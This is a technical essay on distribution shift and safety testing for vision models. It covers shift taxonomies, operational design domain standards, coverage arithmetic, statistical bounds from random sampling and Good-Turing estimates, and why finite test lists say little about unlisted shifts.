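Names for types of shift are inconsistent. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) traces covariate shift to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira and lists "prior probability shift", "target shift" and "global drift" as other names for label shift. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, uses "semantic (label) shift" for the appearance of new classes, while *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), another survey, calls this "Concept/Semantic-shift". A supplier who reports that a model copes with concept shift could therefore mean either a changed labelling rule or new classes.

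Semantic shift also caps accuracy. If 2 percent of the objects belong to none of the model's classes and the model must always pick a class, its accuracy can't exceed 98 percent.

### Why a complete scheme names no failure

The scheme covers every possible shift. If $Q(x)=P(x)$ and $Q(y\mid x)=P(y\mid x)$, then the joint distributions are equal and nothing has shifted. Every shift therefore changes how often images occur, how labels are distributed given an image, or both. This includes the appearance of new classes, provided that "none of the above" counts as a possible $y$.

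These categories are complete in the way that "it will rain tomorrow or it won't" is complete. They apply to any camera, street or model, so they don't help a test engineer decide what to photograph. Dusk, fog, a tilted camera, a muddy lens and a new brand of image sensor can all count as covariate shift, as can changes nobody has thought of and changes that help, such as a move from dusk to noon. The military FMEA standard made its checklist complete in much the same way, by adding a seventh condition for anything peculiar to the system.

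Knowing the category of a shift isn't enough to determine how to respond to it. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that risks and remedies differ between families of shift within the same category. For instance, denoising may help with a grainy image but does nothing for a tilted camera.

### Images that fit more than one category

If the loose horse stands in front of the cyclist and covers half of the bicycle, the image contains both kinds of shift. The cyclist is a case of covariate shift because it belongs to a known class but looks unusual, while the horse is a case of semantic shift because it belongs to no known class. If the model must give the whole image one label, the category of shift depends on which object the label is supposed to describe, and that can't be determined from the pixels.

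Labelling each pixel separately helps when a street scene combines fog with an unknown object, such as a horse. The model should still label the visible part of a cyclist "cyclist" and flag the horse's pixels with a warning. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues test street-scene models on the two problems separately. They generate whole scenes in new weather to measure robustness to covariate shift, and they paint unknown objects into ordinary scenes to test whether a model detects them. Neither test covers an unknown object in new weather.

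Other images are hard to sort because the class boundary is vague. A velomobile, a pedal-powered tricycle with a closed shell, looks more like a small car than a bicycle. An image of one is a covariate shift if the labelling guide counts its rider as a cyclist, but it may be a semantic shift if the guide doesn't cover the case. The cartoon images in *CNS-Bench* have a related problem, since a cartoon toucan is still a toucan but could also fit ImageNet's "comic book" class.

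Corruptions don't always satisfy the strict definition of covariate shift, which requires $P(y\mid x)$ to stay fixed. Strong blur can turn a cyclist into an upright smudge that, in the clean training images, was nearly always a pedestrian. Each photograph keeps its correct label, but $P(y\mid x)$ for that smudge changes. Mild noise comes close to pure covariate shift, while heavy blur, thick fog and coarse pixelation can also change $P(y\mid x)$ because they destroy information that predicted the label.

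*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) separates semantic shift from covariate shift by splitting an image into low frequencies, which carry broad shapes and shading, and high frequencies, which carry fine detail. It defines semantic shift as a change in the low frequencies while the corresponding detail stays about the same, and covariate shift as the reverse. A program can measure this without a person labelling the picture. But fog and brightness change the shading of the whole image, so a photo of a cyclist in fog would not count as a covariate shift under this definition. The difference between two bird species might count as one if they differ only in the texture of their feathers.

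*Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) divides shifts into contextual, semantic and covariate shifts. Its covariates include imaging view, image quality, acquisition protocol and patient group. An image counts as shifted if at least one of its covariates has a value that no training sample has. A hospital that sees more patients from a group already in the training data has a covariate shift under the probability definition but not under this one.

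### What a detector should do with a foggy cyclist

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector computes a score for each image and flags the image if the score crosses a threshold. Researchers generally agree that it should flag an object from a new class, such as a horse when the training data contains no horses. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* holds that a model should make no prediction for such an object.

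Researchers disagree about whether an out-of-distribution detector should flag images with covariate shift, such as fog. *COOkeD* (2025), which proposes a detector built from several classifiers, counts such images as in-distribution, on the grounds that the classifier should be able to classify them. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that a detector should catch them, because covariate shift may make a network's output unreliable.

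| Image | Shift | If the target is new classes | If the target is any shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist at noon | None | Accept | Accept |
| Cyclist in fog | Covariate | Accept | Flag |
| Horse at noon | Semantic | Flag | Flag |
| Horse in fog | Both | Flag | Flag |

The disagreement is confined to one row, but that row can contain many images. Suppose a test set has 900 images of cyclists at noon, 90 of cyclists in fog and 10 of horses, and a detector flags only the fog and horse images, catching all of them. The detector makes no errors if its target is any shift, but 90 of its 100 flags are false alarms if its target is new classes.

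*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes and gives each its own detector. One detects unknown concepts, such as a bicycle, and the other detects conditions that may reduce performance, such as night. This seems the most sensible arrangement for a vehicle, which might slow down in the dark but brake for an unknown object. The paper also criticizes OOD benchmarks for not specifying which shift they aim to capture.

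Many benchmarks for out-of-distribution detection take their unknown objects from a separate dataset with a different look, so a detector can score well by detecting the look alone. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) added images of known classes with an unfamiliar appearance (covariate shift) and counted them as in-distribution. The leading detectors then did much worse, especially when the unknown classes resembled the known ones, because they mistook unfamiliar versions of known classes for new ones. A simple statistical model of low-level image features detected covariate shift almost perfectly, so detecting it doesn't require understanding what an image shows.

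Researchers still use this stricter test. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) applies it to methods that adjust a network's internal signals to make unknown classes stand out, and finds that its own method performs about as well as most rivals but worse than an older one, ASH. It also checks whether such adjustments reduce ordinary classification accuracy on corrupted images. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, average accuracy held steady, but one variant became much more accurate under contrast corruption and less accurate under other corruptions.

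One protocol in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) splits ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 314 known classes and 686 new ones. The known classes are those that appear in two collections of artistic renditions and difficult photographs. The protocol adds sketches and newer photographs of the same classes, and treats all of these images as shifted examples of known classes. It uses ordinary ImageNet photographs for the new classes. A detector that reacts to style will get both groups wrong, because the known classes look strange and the new ones look normal.

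### Operating conditions in the standards

Safety engineers need to specify where a system may run, and a category such as covariate shift doesn't include that information. They state it as an operational design domain (ODD). SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, defines the ODD as the conditions a driving system is specifically designed for. These include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. One example in J3016 is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour.

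J3016 is a vocabulary, and its definition of an operational design domain has no fixed list of attributes. It also leaves the boundary of the domain slightly imprecise. In one example, a highway system requires clearly visible lane lines but can handle a short faded stretch by using a map and the vehicle ahead. It asks the human to take over only when the lines stay hidden for longer. The SAE International edition of April 2021 is still current, but an identical text published with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is due for revision, so the wording may change.

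BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), a British specification numbered PAS 1883, set a minimum hierarchy of attributes for describing an ODD. It contributed to an international standard, ISO 34503, which ISO (2023) published in August 2023 and which is still in its first edition. BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) is a guide to applying ISO 34503 and no longer contains the taxonomy material that the international standard replaced, so citing PAS 1883 as the list of attributes is out of date.

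ISO 34503 has three top categories, which Connected Automated Driving's *New ISO standard for the safety of self-driving vehicles* (2023) explains as things that don't move, the weather and other atmospheric conditions, and everything that moves. Scenery covers zones, junctions, bridges and the road itself, including its lanes, signs, edges and surface. Environmental conditions cover temperature, wind, rain, snow, particles in the air, lighting and radio connectivity. Dynamic elements cover other traffic and the vehicle itself. The term includes any movable object or actor, so even a loose horse counts. The taxonomy can therefore classify almost anything, but it doesn't indicate whether a detector will detect it.

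The standard distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the real conditions where the vehicle will run. ISO states that, in all practical cases, an ODD definition won't cover everything in the target domain. It therefore asks for an objective boundary and a safe fallback when the vehicle crosses it. Developers must analyse how well their test scenarios cover the ODD, and they should also test outside it to prevent the system from being used where it wasn't meant to operate.

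Aviation has also adopted the operational design domain (ODD). *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) describes the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) definition as similar to the one for cars but extended to any AI-based system and its machine-learned parts. The paper also distinguishes an ODD's taxonomy, which gives the parameters and their ranges, from its ontology, which describes how the parameters constrain one another. For example, a car's speed and turning radius each have a range, but a fast car can't make the tightest turn. Much of the difficulty in defining an ODD lies in the ontology, because experts can usually state a range but often can't state how a dozen ranges interact.

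Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) report in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* that the April 2024 issue of EASA's machine learning guidance requires applicants to test their systems on data that span the entire operational design domain (ODD), to a "necessary level" of completeness. The guidance suggests dividing the parameter space into boxes and checking the data in each, but Stefani and colleagues point out that it doesn't settle how to demonstrate that level of completeness.

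### Guide words along the imaging chain

An ODD describes conditions that a driver or a weather station could report. *CV-HAZOP*, the hazard list by Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, starts instead from how a vision system produces its output. Light leaves a source, travels through air, bounces off objects and enters a camera, and an algorithm processes the resulting image. The analyst applies the guide words to each of these parts in turn.

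For a light source, the guide word "no" gives darkness and "more" gives glare. For an object, "part of" gives a half-hidden cyclist, and "as well as" could give a reflection that makes one cyclist appear twice. For the lens, "other than" could suggest a drop of water on the glass. Some of these conditions do not fit naturally into an operational design domain (ODD). For example, low sun on a wet road combines lighting, rainfall and surface, which ISO 34503 lists separately, but the image is harmed by the reflection they produce together.

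*CV-HAZOP* is therefore closer to what the model receives, but its method has a weakness: each entry changes only one thing. Its original 900-odd entries make more than 400,000 possible pairs, too many for any team to photograph.

### Counting combinations

The same arithmetic applies to an ODD. Suppose it has ten attributes, such as rain, lighting and road type, with four values each. A complete set of tests would need

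$$4^{10}=1{,}048{,}576$$

combinations. A common compromise, which software testers call pairwise coverage, requires only that every value of every attribute appear at least once with every value of every other. For $k$ attributes with $v$ values each, the number of value combinations of size $t$ is

$$\binom{k}{t}v^{t}.$$

There are $45\times16=720$ possible pairs of attribute values. Each test contains 45 of them, one for every two attributes, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover all 720.

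A team that runs 30 such tests can truthfully report 100 percent pairwise coverage while having tested about 0.003 percent of the full combinations. The 30 tests can contain at most 3,600 of the 7,680 possible triples of conditions, so more than half the triples are untested. If the model fails only at night, in rain, with faded lane markings, the team may well have tested each pair of these conditions but never all three together. Pairwise testing is a good choice where one or two conditions cause most failures. Whether that holds for neural networks that process images is an empirical question.

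The percentage also depends on the number of values chosen for each attribute. If each of the ten attributes has eight values instead of four, there are about 1.07 billion combinations, and the same tests cover roughly a thousandth of the share they covered before.

### Two proposals from 2026

Stefani and colleagues try to make full coverage affordable by shrinking the space before counting it. Engineers merge related parameters where they can, such as the type and intensity of rain. They work out which parameters depend on one another, and remove combinations that physics rules out or that pose no danger. They then cut what remains into bins, with finer bins where small differences matter more. If $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of remaining bin combinations, coverage is

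$$r_{\text{cov}}=\frac{|\mathcal{B}_{\text{covered}}|}{|\mathcal{B}|},$$

and they accept only $r_{\text{cov}}=1$. A combination counts as covered if at least one recorded data point falls inside it. This is a stricter standard than EASA's phrase "necessary level" seems to require.

Stefani and colleagues' test case is VerticalCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its inputs are the relative altitude (100 bins), the two aircraft's vertical speeds (32 bins each), the seconds until they are closest (60 bins), and the previous advice (9 bins), with no camera images. These make 55,296,000 combinations. They collapsed the previous advice and the other aircraft's vertical speed to one bin each, which left 192,000.

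Physics then removed more. A collision is possible only if the aircraft can close the altitude gap in time. With a near-miss threshold of 100 feet and a top vertical speed of 3,200 feet per minute, the largest gap that matters $\tau$ seconds before the closest approach is

$$h_{\max}(\tau)=\min\left(1500,\;100+\tfrac{3200}{60}\,\tau\right)\ \text{feet}.$$

For example, the analysis excludes gaps above about 633 feet at ten seconds out. It also excludes encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart. These exclusions cut the number of combinations by 60 percent, to 76,416.

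The team then checked 1.97 million rows of data from its earlier simulations. The rows covered 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, or 3.36 percent. With the physical constraints applied, they covered 2,001 of 76,416, or 2.62 percent. The constraints excluded more than two thirds of the combinations the data had covered. Low coverage is unsurprising because the scenarios weren't written with coverage in mind, but it shows that even nearly two million rows can leave most combinations untested. The method's most useful product is probably its list of the 74,415 missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new scenarios.

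The reduction keeps every safety-relevant combination only under certain assumptions. The 60 percent cut follows from physics, but the much larger cut before it, 99.7 percent, depends partly on the other aircraft flying level in all the scenarios, and a real one may climb. Stefani and colleagues give an adjusted formula for that case, which adds the two aircraft's top speeds, but don't apply it. Leaving out aircraft that are moving apart is also safe only if the system gives sensible advice there, because a wrong order to climb could bring them back together.

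Christensen and colleagues, an overlapping team at the German Aerospace Center, attack a different problem: nobody may be able to write the ODD down in the first place. They derive it from recorded operation. Each recorded state $x_i$ becomes an anchor with a smooth bump around it, $\alpha_i(x)$, which is 1 at the anchor and falls toward 0 with distance. The bumps combine as

$$\alpha(x)=1-\prod_{i}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr),$$

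so a state with values of 0.6 and 0.5 from two nearby anchors gets $1-0.4\times0.5=0.8$. A state belongs to the ODD if $\alpha(x)$ reaches a threshold, which engineers set on held-back data so that it wrongly excludes no more than, say, 10 percent of similar states. If they know of states that must stay outside, the program narrows the nearest bumps until those states score low enough.

The simpler alternative is a convex hull, the shape a rubber sheet would take if stretched around all the points. A hull fills in any holes and hollows. On a banana-shaped test domain, the overlap between the derived region and the true one was 0.775 for the new method and 0.338 for the hull, where 1 is a perfect match. On a ring, both scored about 0.89, even though the hull included the hole in the middle.

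For a realistic test, Christensen and colleagues used 622,110 recorded states from the vertical collision-avoidance system and 385,925 from its horizontal counterpart, and compared the derived ODDs with the known ones on a million new points each. Precision was above 0.99 at every threshold, so almost everything inside the derived ODDs belonged there. Recall was poor: at the threshold meant to exclude 10 percent of similar states, the derived ODDs contained only 59 percent of the valid points for the vertical system and 46 percent for the horizontal one. Much of the permitted space was missing from the recordings, and the method sensibly left it out of the derived ODDs.

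A separate check used a version of the vertical system's domain with a region cut out. The hull wrongly accepted 54.7 percent of the points in that region, while the new method accepted 4.2 percent, or 0.55 percent when the excluded points were supplied. But a five-dimensional test with sparse data went badly. At a fixed threshold, the overlap with the true domain was at most 0.029 under the standard width setting and up to 0.591 under another. A road ODD has far more than five attributes, so the method may scale poorly to one.

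Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds conditions where data are dense, which are not necessarily safe. If a fleet has often driven through a dangerous junction, the method includes that junction in the operational design domain (ODD). They also didn't test what happens when conditions drift after the recordings end, which matters most for unlisted shifts.

### Conditions in words, failures in pixels

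One objection to using an ODD for a vision model is that it describes conditions in words and physical units, while the model works on pixels. "Urban junction, night, moderate rain" fits countless images. A raindrop on the lens may hide the cyclist in one image and cover only sky in another, yet either image is enough to mark the combination as covered.

Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient, since it shows that a region has been tested but not whether the model behaves correctly there. They also concede that similar inputs may be far apart in a network's internal representation, or different inputs close together. For later work, they suggest measuring coverage in that internal space as well, and planting faults deliberately to see whether the tests catch them. Christensen and colleagues similarly present a derived ODD as one piece of evidence within a larger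 safety argument.

That reply is honest, but accepting it means giving up most of what a vision engineer would want. Measuring coverage of the network's internal space may not recover it. If a network represents the horse and the cyclist almost identically, tests with cyclists will make the horse's region look covered even if no horse was tested.

The collision-avoidance case studies can't show how serious the gap is, because it doesn't arise in them. VerticalCAS takes the ODD parameters themselves as input. One of its bins spans 30 feet of altitude, 200 feet per minute of vertical speed and one second, so with the other two inputs fixed, a single test is fairly informative about the rest of the bin. For a camera image, ten attributes leave most of the 150,528 pixel values undetermined, so a single test is much less informative about the rest of its bin.

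A program can link a taxonomy's terms to images by identifying the conditions each image shows. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tried this with vision-language models. They collected ten photographs for each of 232 concepts, based partly on ISO 34503, such as types of road marking, weather and signs that are hard to read, and asked the models to name what each photograph showed. GPT-4o found the right concept 40 percent of the time when given a plain list of labels. It reached 73 percent when the task was split among five specialist prompts, each with step-by-step instructions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well.

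Both models are old, and newer ones may do better. But the photographs were mostly taken in daytime and each showed its concept clearly, which makes the test easier than one using photographs from a wet night. A vision model that labels conditions may also fail in the same fog as the model under test. Ünal and colleagues judge 73 percent too low for a vehicle to rely on when deciding whether it is still inside its operational design domain, but good enough for checking routes in advance, where people can catch the mistakes.

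## What a finite list can prove about unlisted shifts

Full coverage of a list, whether its entries are corruptions or operating conditions, doesn't limit how badly a model can do outside it. An invented classifier shows why. It first checks whether an image is clean or has one of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. If so, it gives the correct label. For every other image it answers "toucan":

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}\text{the correct label}&\text{if }x\text{ is clean or has a listed corruption,}\\ \text{toucan}&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

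Suppose a classifier labels every image correctly under the 15 listed corruptions, at every severity, but answers "toucan" on any shift it can tell apart from them. Its mCE is zero, yet on those other shifts it is right only when the photograph shows a toucan, as one in 1,000 ImageNet validation images does. Testing a sixteenth corruption would reveal this failure, but not in a version that recognises all 16. Such a classifier can be built for any finite list, so scores on the list imply nothing about unlisted shifts without an assumption that links the two.

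Nobody would deliberately build such a classifier, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce one, but the latter is a claim about how networks learn and needs its own evidence. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) states that bounding error under shift is impossible without assumptions, and it assumes that the true labelling rule is not too complex. If every reasonably simple rule that fits the known labels would give the classifier a low error on the new images, then its error is probably low. The assumption seems reasonable for many shifts, but the method also requires images from the new conditions, which are unavailable for a shift nobody has thought of.

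### What unlabelled images leave open

Even with those images, an engineer may not be able to work out the model's accuracy. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) assume complete knowledge of the training source and the new images, but not of the new labels. They prove that this information determines an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if some assumption about the shift also fixes $P(y\mid x)$ under the new conditions.

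Suppose a camera records equal numbers of cyclists and pedestrians. From a distance, 40 percent of the cyclists and 90 percent of the pedestrians look like upright shapes, and the rest look wide. A classifier that labels upright shapes as pedestrians and wide ones as cyclists is right 75 percent of the time. In another city, 80 percent of the shapes are upright, up from 65. If this is covariate shift, an upright shape is as likely to be a pedestrian as before, and accuracy is 73 percent. If it is label shift, the city has a larger share of pedestrians, and accuracy is 84 percent. The unlabelled images are the same in both cases, so a method that estimates accuracy from them correctly under one kind of shift will be wrong under the other.

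Estimation can still be useful. Garg and colleagues propose a method that counts the new images the model labels with confidence above a threshold set on familiar data. Across many shifts, including ImageNet-C, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They add that every method, including theirs, must fail on some shifts.

Listing more conditions doesn't necessarily help either. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) consider a diagnostic tool trained at well-funded hospitals and then used on a rural population. If all the observed populations are identical and the rural one is very different, data from a hundred hospitals are no more informative about it than data from one. They therefore set a more modest goal. Each observed population rules out the models that do badly on it, and the learner must do nearly as well on the new population as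 the worst model that remains. When the observed populations are uninformative, some terrible models remain, as the toucan classifier would after every test in ImageNet-C, and a learner can meet the goal while doing terribly on the new population.

### If corruption types were a random sample

Random sampling is one way out, because it links the tested types to the untested ones without any claim about how images or networks work. Suppose someone drew corruption types at random from a pool of all the types that matter. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, define what could be called the failing share, the probability that a randomly drawn condition gives the model an error above a threshold $\tau$. If the failing share is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent draws contain no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the 95 percent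 upper bound after a perfect record:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a model passes tests on all 15 types, the upper bound on the share of all types it fails on is about 18 percent. A model that fails on 18 percent of all types would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 15 tests. With one failure among the 15, the bound rises to about 28 percent. Lowering it to 1 percent takes 299 types without a failure.

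Those figures assume 15 independent draws, but ImageNet-C's types overlap. Laugros and colleagues found six clusters among corruptions, and if ImageNet-C's types amount to only six independent draws, the bound is about 39 percent. Testing more photographs per type doesn't tighten the bound. A million foggy images would measure accuracy in that fog very precisely but still count as one draw from the pool of types.

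The formula also requires that the choice of model not depend on the results. If developers choose or train a model using the 15 types, its record on them is partly a product of that choice. Dwork, Hu and Shao handle this case with a quantity they call the domain shattering dimension, $d$. It is the size of the largest set of conditions for which the available models include every possible record of passes and failures, with a small margin between passing and failing. For 15 conditions, that means 32,768 different records. When a suitable model exists and the developers pick the one whose worst error on the sampled conditions is lowest, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its failing share is at most on the order of

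$$\frac{d\log^2 n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

Toucan classifiers can produce any record on any set of distinguishable corruptions, so $d$ is unbounded for them and the theorem gives no guarantee. Even with $d=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, and ignoring the unstated constant, the bound for 15 types is about 0.69. The theorem is more useful for showing how the number of types must grow than for certifying a particular model.

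The theorem's use of the worst error matters because an average like ImageNet-C's can be low even when the error in some conditions is high. In Dwork, Hu and Shao's example, a model that errs 50 percent of the time in half of the conditions and never in the rest has a lower average error than one that errs 30 percent of the time in every condition.

### Why a hand-picked list isn't a sample

These bounds don't apply to ImageNet-C as it stands, because Hendrycks and Dietterich chose its entries. Software engineers have long distinguished tests that look for faults from tests that estimate reliability. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) apply this distinction to self-driving cars in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*. A reliability estimate needs an operational profile, which gives the probability of each input in real use. They describe an operational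 design domain (ODD) as an operational profile without the probabilities. Even 100 percent coverage of a scenario list therefore leaves the remaining risk unknown.

Finding more faults doesn't necessarily make a system much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite E. Adams's study of large IBM software systems, in which over 60 percent of the faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing dozens of these could improve reliability less than fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

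If researchers hand-pick corruptions harsher than most real conditions, a model that passes may deserve more trust than the random-sampling formula implies. But nobody knows how much more, and a public list becomes easier to pass as developers tune their models to it.

An engineer could restore the sampling assumption by drawing tests at random from a large register. If a model passed 299 random entries from the *CV-HAZOP* checklist, the engineer could be 95 percent confident that it fails on at most about 1 percent of the checklist. This result would apply only to the checklist. To estimate how often the model fails on a road, the engineer would have to sample conditions there, for instance by recording them at randomly chosen times and places. Zhao and colleagues also note that a list of scenarios can support a reliability estimate if the testers know how often each scenario, and each variation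 within it, occurs.

### Estimating how much is still unseen

Random observation has another benefit, which is that the counts contain information about what is missing. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the probability that the next observation will be of a type not seen before. If $f_1$ is the number of types seen exactly once in $n$ observations, the estimate is

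$$\hat M_0=\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

Suppose a team logs 200 randomly timed disturbances to a street camera: 90 cases of rain on the lens, 60 of low sun, 30 of fog, 12 of mud, and eight types that each occur once, such as a spider's web. The share of disturbances whose type occurs only once, $8/200$, estimates the chance that the next disturbance will be of a new type at about 4 percent.

Entries whose type appears only once are counted because each would be new relative to the other 199 if it were removed from the log, and a randomly removed entry is one of these 8 times in 200. Lee and Böhme (2024) explain in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* that the estimate is therefore unbiased for a sample with one observation fewer, and that its typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. They also searched automatically for better formulas and reduced the mean squared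 error by about a fifth.

The 4 percent is the combined probability of all unseen types. It could consist of 40 types with a probability of 0.1 percent each, or 4,000 types with a probability of 0.001 percent each. It doesn't show whether the model fails on them, but it does limit their effect on average accuracy. If the model is right 95 percent of the time on the types already seen, its overall accuracy is between 91.2 percent (if it gets every unseen type wrong) and 95.2 percent (if it gets them all right).

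The formula gives an absurd answer for ImageNet-C. Each of the 15 types is listed once, so $f_1/n=15/15$, and the estimated chance that the next type is new is 100 percent. This happens because a catalogue merges repeated observations into one entry, which discards the counts the estimate needs.

Video causes the opposite problem. Five seconds of hail at 30 frames a second produce 150 images. If the team counts frames, hail won't be counted as a type seen only once, and the estimate will fall toward zero no matter how many strange conditions remain unseen. The team has to count separate encounters instead of frames.

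The answer also depends on how finely the team divides its types. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) measured the share of wearable motion-sensor data that falls in states with too few examples. They divided 1,533 short recordings from two people into 14 states by activity, then into 44 by adding the sensor's tilt, and then into 78 by adding the intensity of movement. Each refinement raised that share. When they divided another dataset still more finely, about 95 percent of the data fell in states with fewer than five examples. They got the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis.

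Pal and colleagues overreach when they take this match as evidence of a general property of machine learning, because almost any small dataset will reach 95 percent if someone divides it finely enough. They also calculated these figures from observed frequencies, which give an unseen state a probability of zero, so the 95 percent isn't a Good-Turing estimate. The effect of refinement is still real and applies to cameras, just as dividing an ODD's attributes more finely lowers its coverage.

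A related calculation gives the amount of data needed to find every type above a chosen frequency. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) uses the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many random coupons a person must draw to complete a set. A team needs 2,995 independent encounters for a 95 percent chance of seeing one particular type that makes up 0.1 percent of encounters. There can be at most 1,000 such types, and about 9,900 encounters are enough for a 95 percent chance of seeing them all. The team can still miss types below the chosen frequency, which is harmless only if their combined probability is small.

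### Koopman's heavy tail

Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks it may not be small. In his NASA workshop talk *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), he compared two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles and fix every surprise they find. The table adds the Good-Turing estimates to his figures.

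| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between encounters with one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises met during testing | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share of kinds seen | Nearly all | About 1 percent |
| Kinds seen exactly once | Almost none | About 990 |
| Good-Turing estimate of unseen share | About 0 | About 99 percent |
| Miles per surprise after the fixes | Very many | 1.01 million |

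In the second world, a billion miles of testing and about a thousand fixes make the car 1 percent better. The risk has a heavy tail, meaning that each kind of surprise is very rare, but there are so many kinds that together they account for most of the risk. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) concludes that finding enough of the unknown hazards may cost more than anyone can pay, even when all the evidence about known hazards looks good.

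The developers can at least tell which case they are in, because the two test logs look completely different. Heavy tails also help the Good-Turing estimate in one respect. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) reports Ohannessian and Dahleh's result that the ratio of the estimate to the true value converges to one as data accumulate if the rare types follow a certain kind of heavy tail, roughly a power law. This convergence is not guaranteed in general.

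Koopman's example shows what a heavy tail would do, and his slide on the real world's distribution has a question mark. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he later argues for a heavy tail from combinations of ordinary things, such as a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign. If the person is leaning on a fixed pole, the car should stop and then go, but if the person is a construction worker holding the sign, the car should stay until the worker turns it. Combinations multiply quickly, as the arithmetic of combinatorial coverage shows, so a very large number of rare situations is plausible. However, part of his conclusion follows from his definitions. He counts any mistake without an equipment fault as an edge case, so a car that still makes mistakes has edge cases, whatever the shape of the tail.

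The calculation also assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. If each of the thousand fixes also removed 49 kinds that testing had missed, with no overlap, half of the 100,000 kinds would be gone and the car would go two million miles between surprises. Koopman is pessimistic about this too, noting that retraining may not fix even the case it targets. How far a fix carries over to other failures has to be measured, and it probably affects the outcome more than the number of kinds does.

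### An error bound with a term nobody can measure

The best-known theorem on error under a new distribution comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let $S$ be the training source, $T$ the new one and $\mathcal H$ the set of classifiers under consideration. For every $h$ in $\mathcal H$,

$$\epsilon_T(h)\le\epsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(S,T)+\lambda.$$

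Here $\epsilon_S(h)$ and $\epsilon_T(h)$ are the classifier's error rates on the two sources. The middle term measures how different the sources look to classifiers in $\mathcal H$:

$$\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(S,T)=\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\left|P_S\big(h(x)\ne h'(x)\big)-P_T\big(h(x)\ne h'(x)\big)\right|.$$

Two classifiers in $\mathcal H$ may disagree at different rates on images from the two sources, and this term is the largest such difference for any pair. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error, $\epsilon_S+\epsilon_T$, that any single classifier in $\mathcal H$ achieves.

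To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $\lambda$. When $h$ is wrong on an image from $T$, either $h^*$ is also wrong or the two disagree, so $\epsilon_T(h)$ is at most $\epsilon_T(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement on $T$. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on $S$ by at most the bound's middle term. Their rate of disagreement on $S$ is at most $\epsilon_S(h)+\epsilon_S(h^*)$, because at least one of them must be wrong whenever they differ.

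Suppose a classifier has 5 percent error on clear days, the largest gap in disagreement between clear and foggy days is 40 points, and $\lambda$ is 3 percent. The theorem guarantees an error of at most 48 percent in fog. The true error might be 8 percent, because the gap comes from the worst pair of classifiers, which may be very different from the one in use.

Measuring that gap requires foggy images. *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023), which applies the theory to text, notes that one can estimate the divergence from samples of both sources. The estimate therefore requires images from $T$, though they don't need labels. Nobody has collected or generated images for an unlisted shift, so the classifiers can't be compared on it. An engineer who had those images could add the shift to the list.

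Without images, the engineer has to assume a value, and only the maximum is safe. The toucan classifier and a classifier that is right on every image agree on all the listed images but disagree on 99.9 percent of images under a balanced unlisted shift. If $\mathcal H$ contains both, the middle term is at least 0.999, and the theorem guarantees only that the error is at most about 100 percent.

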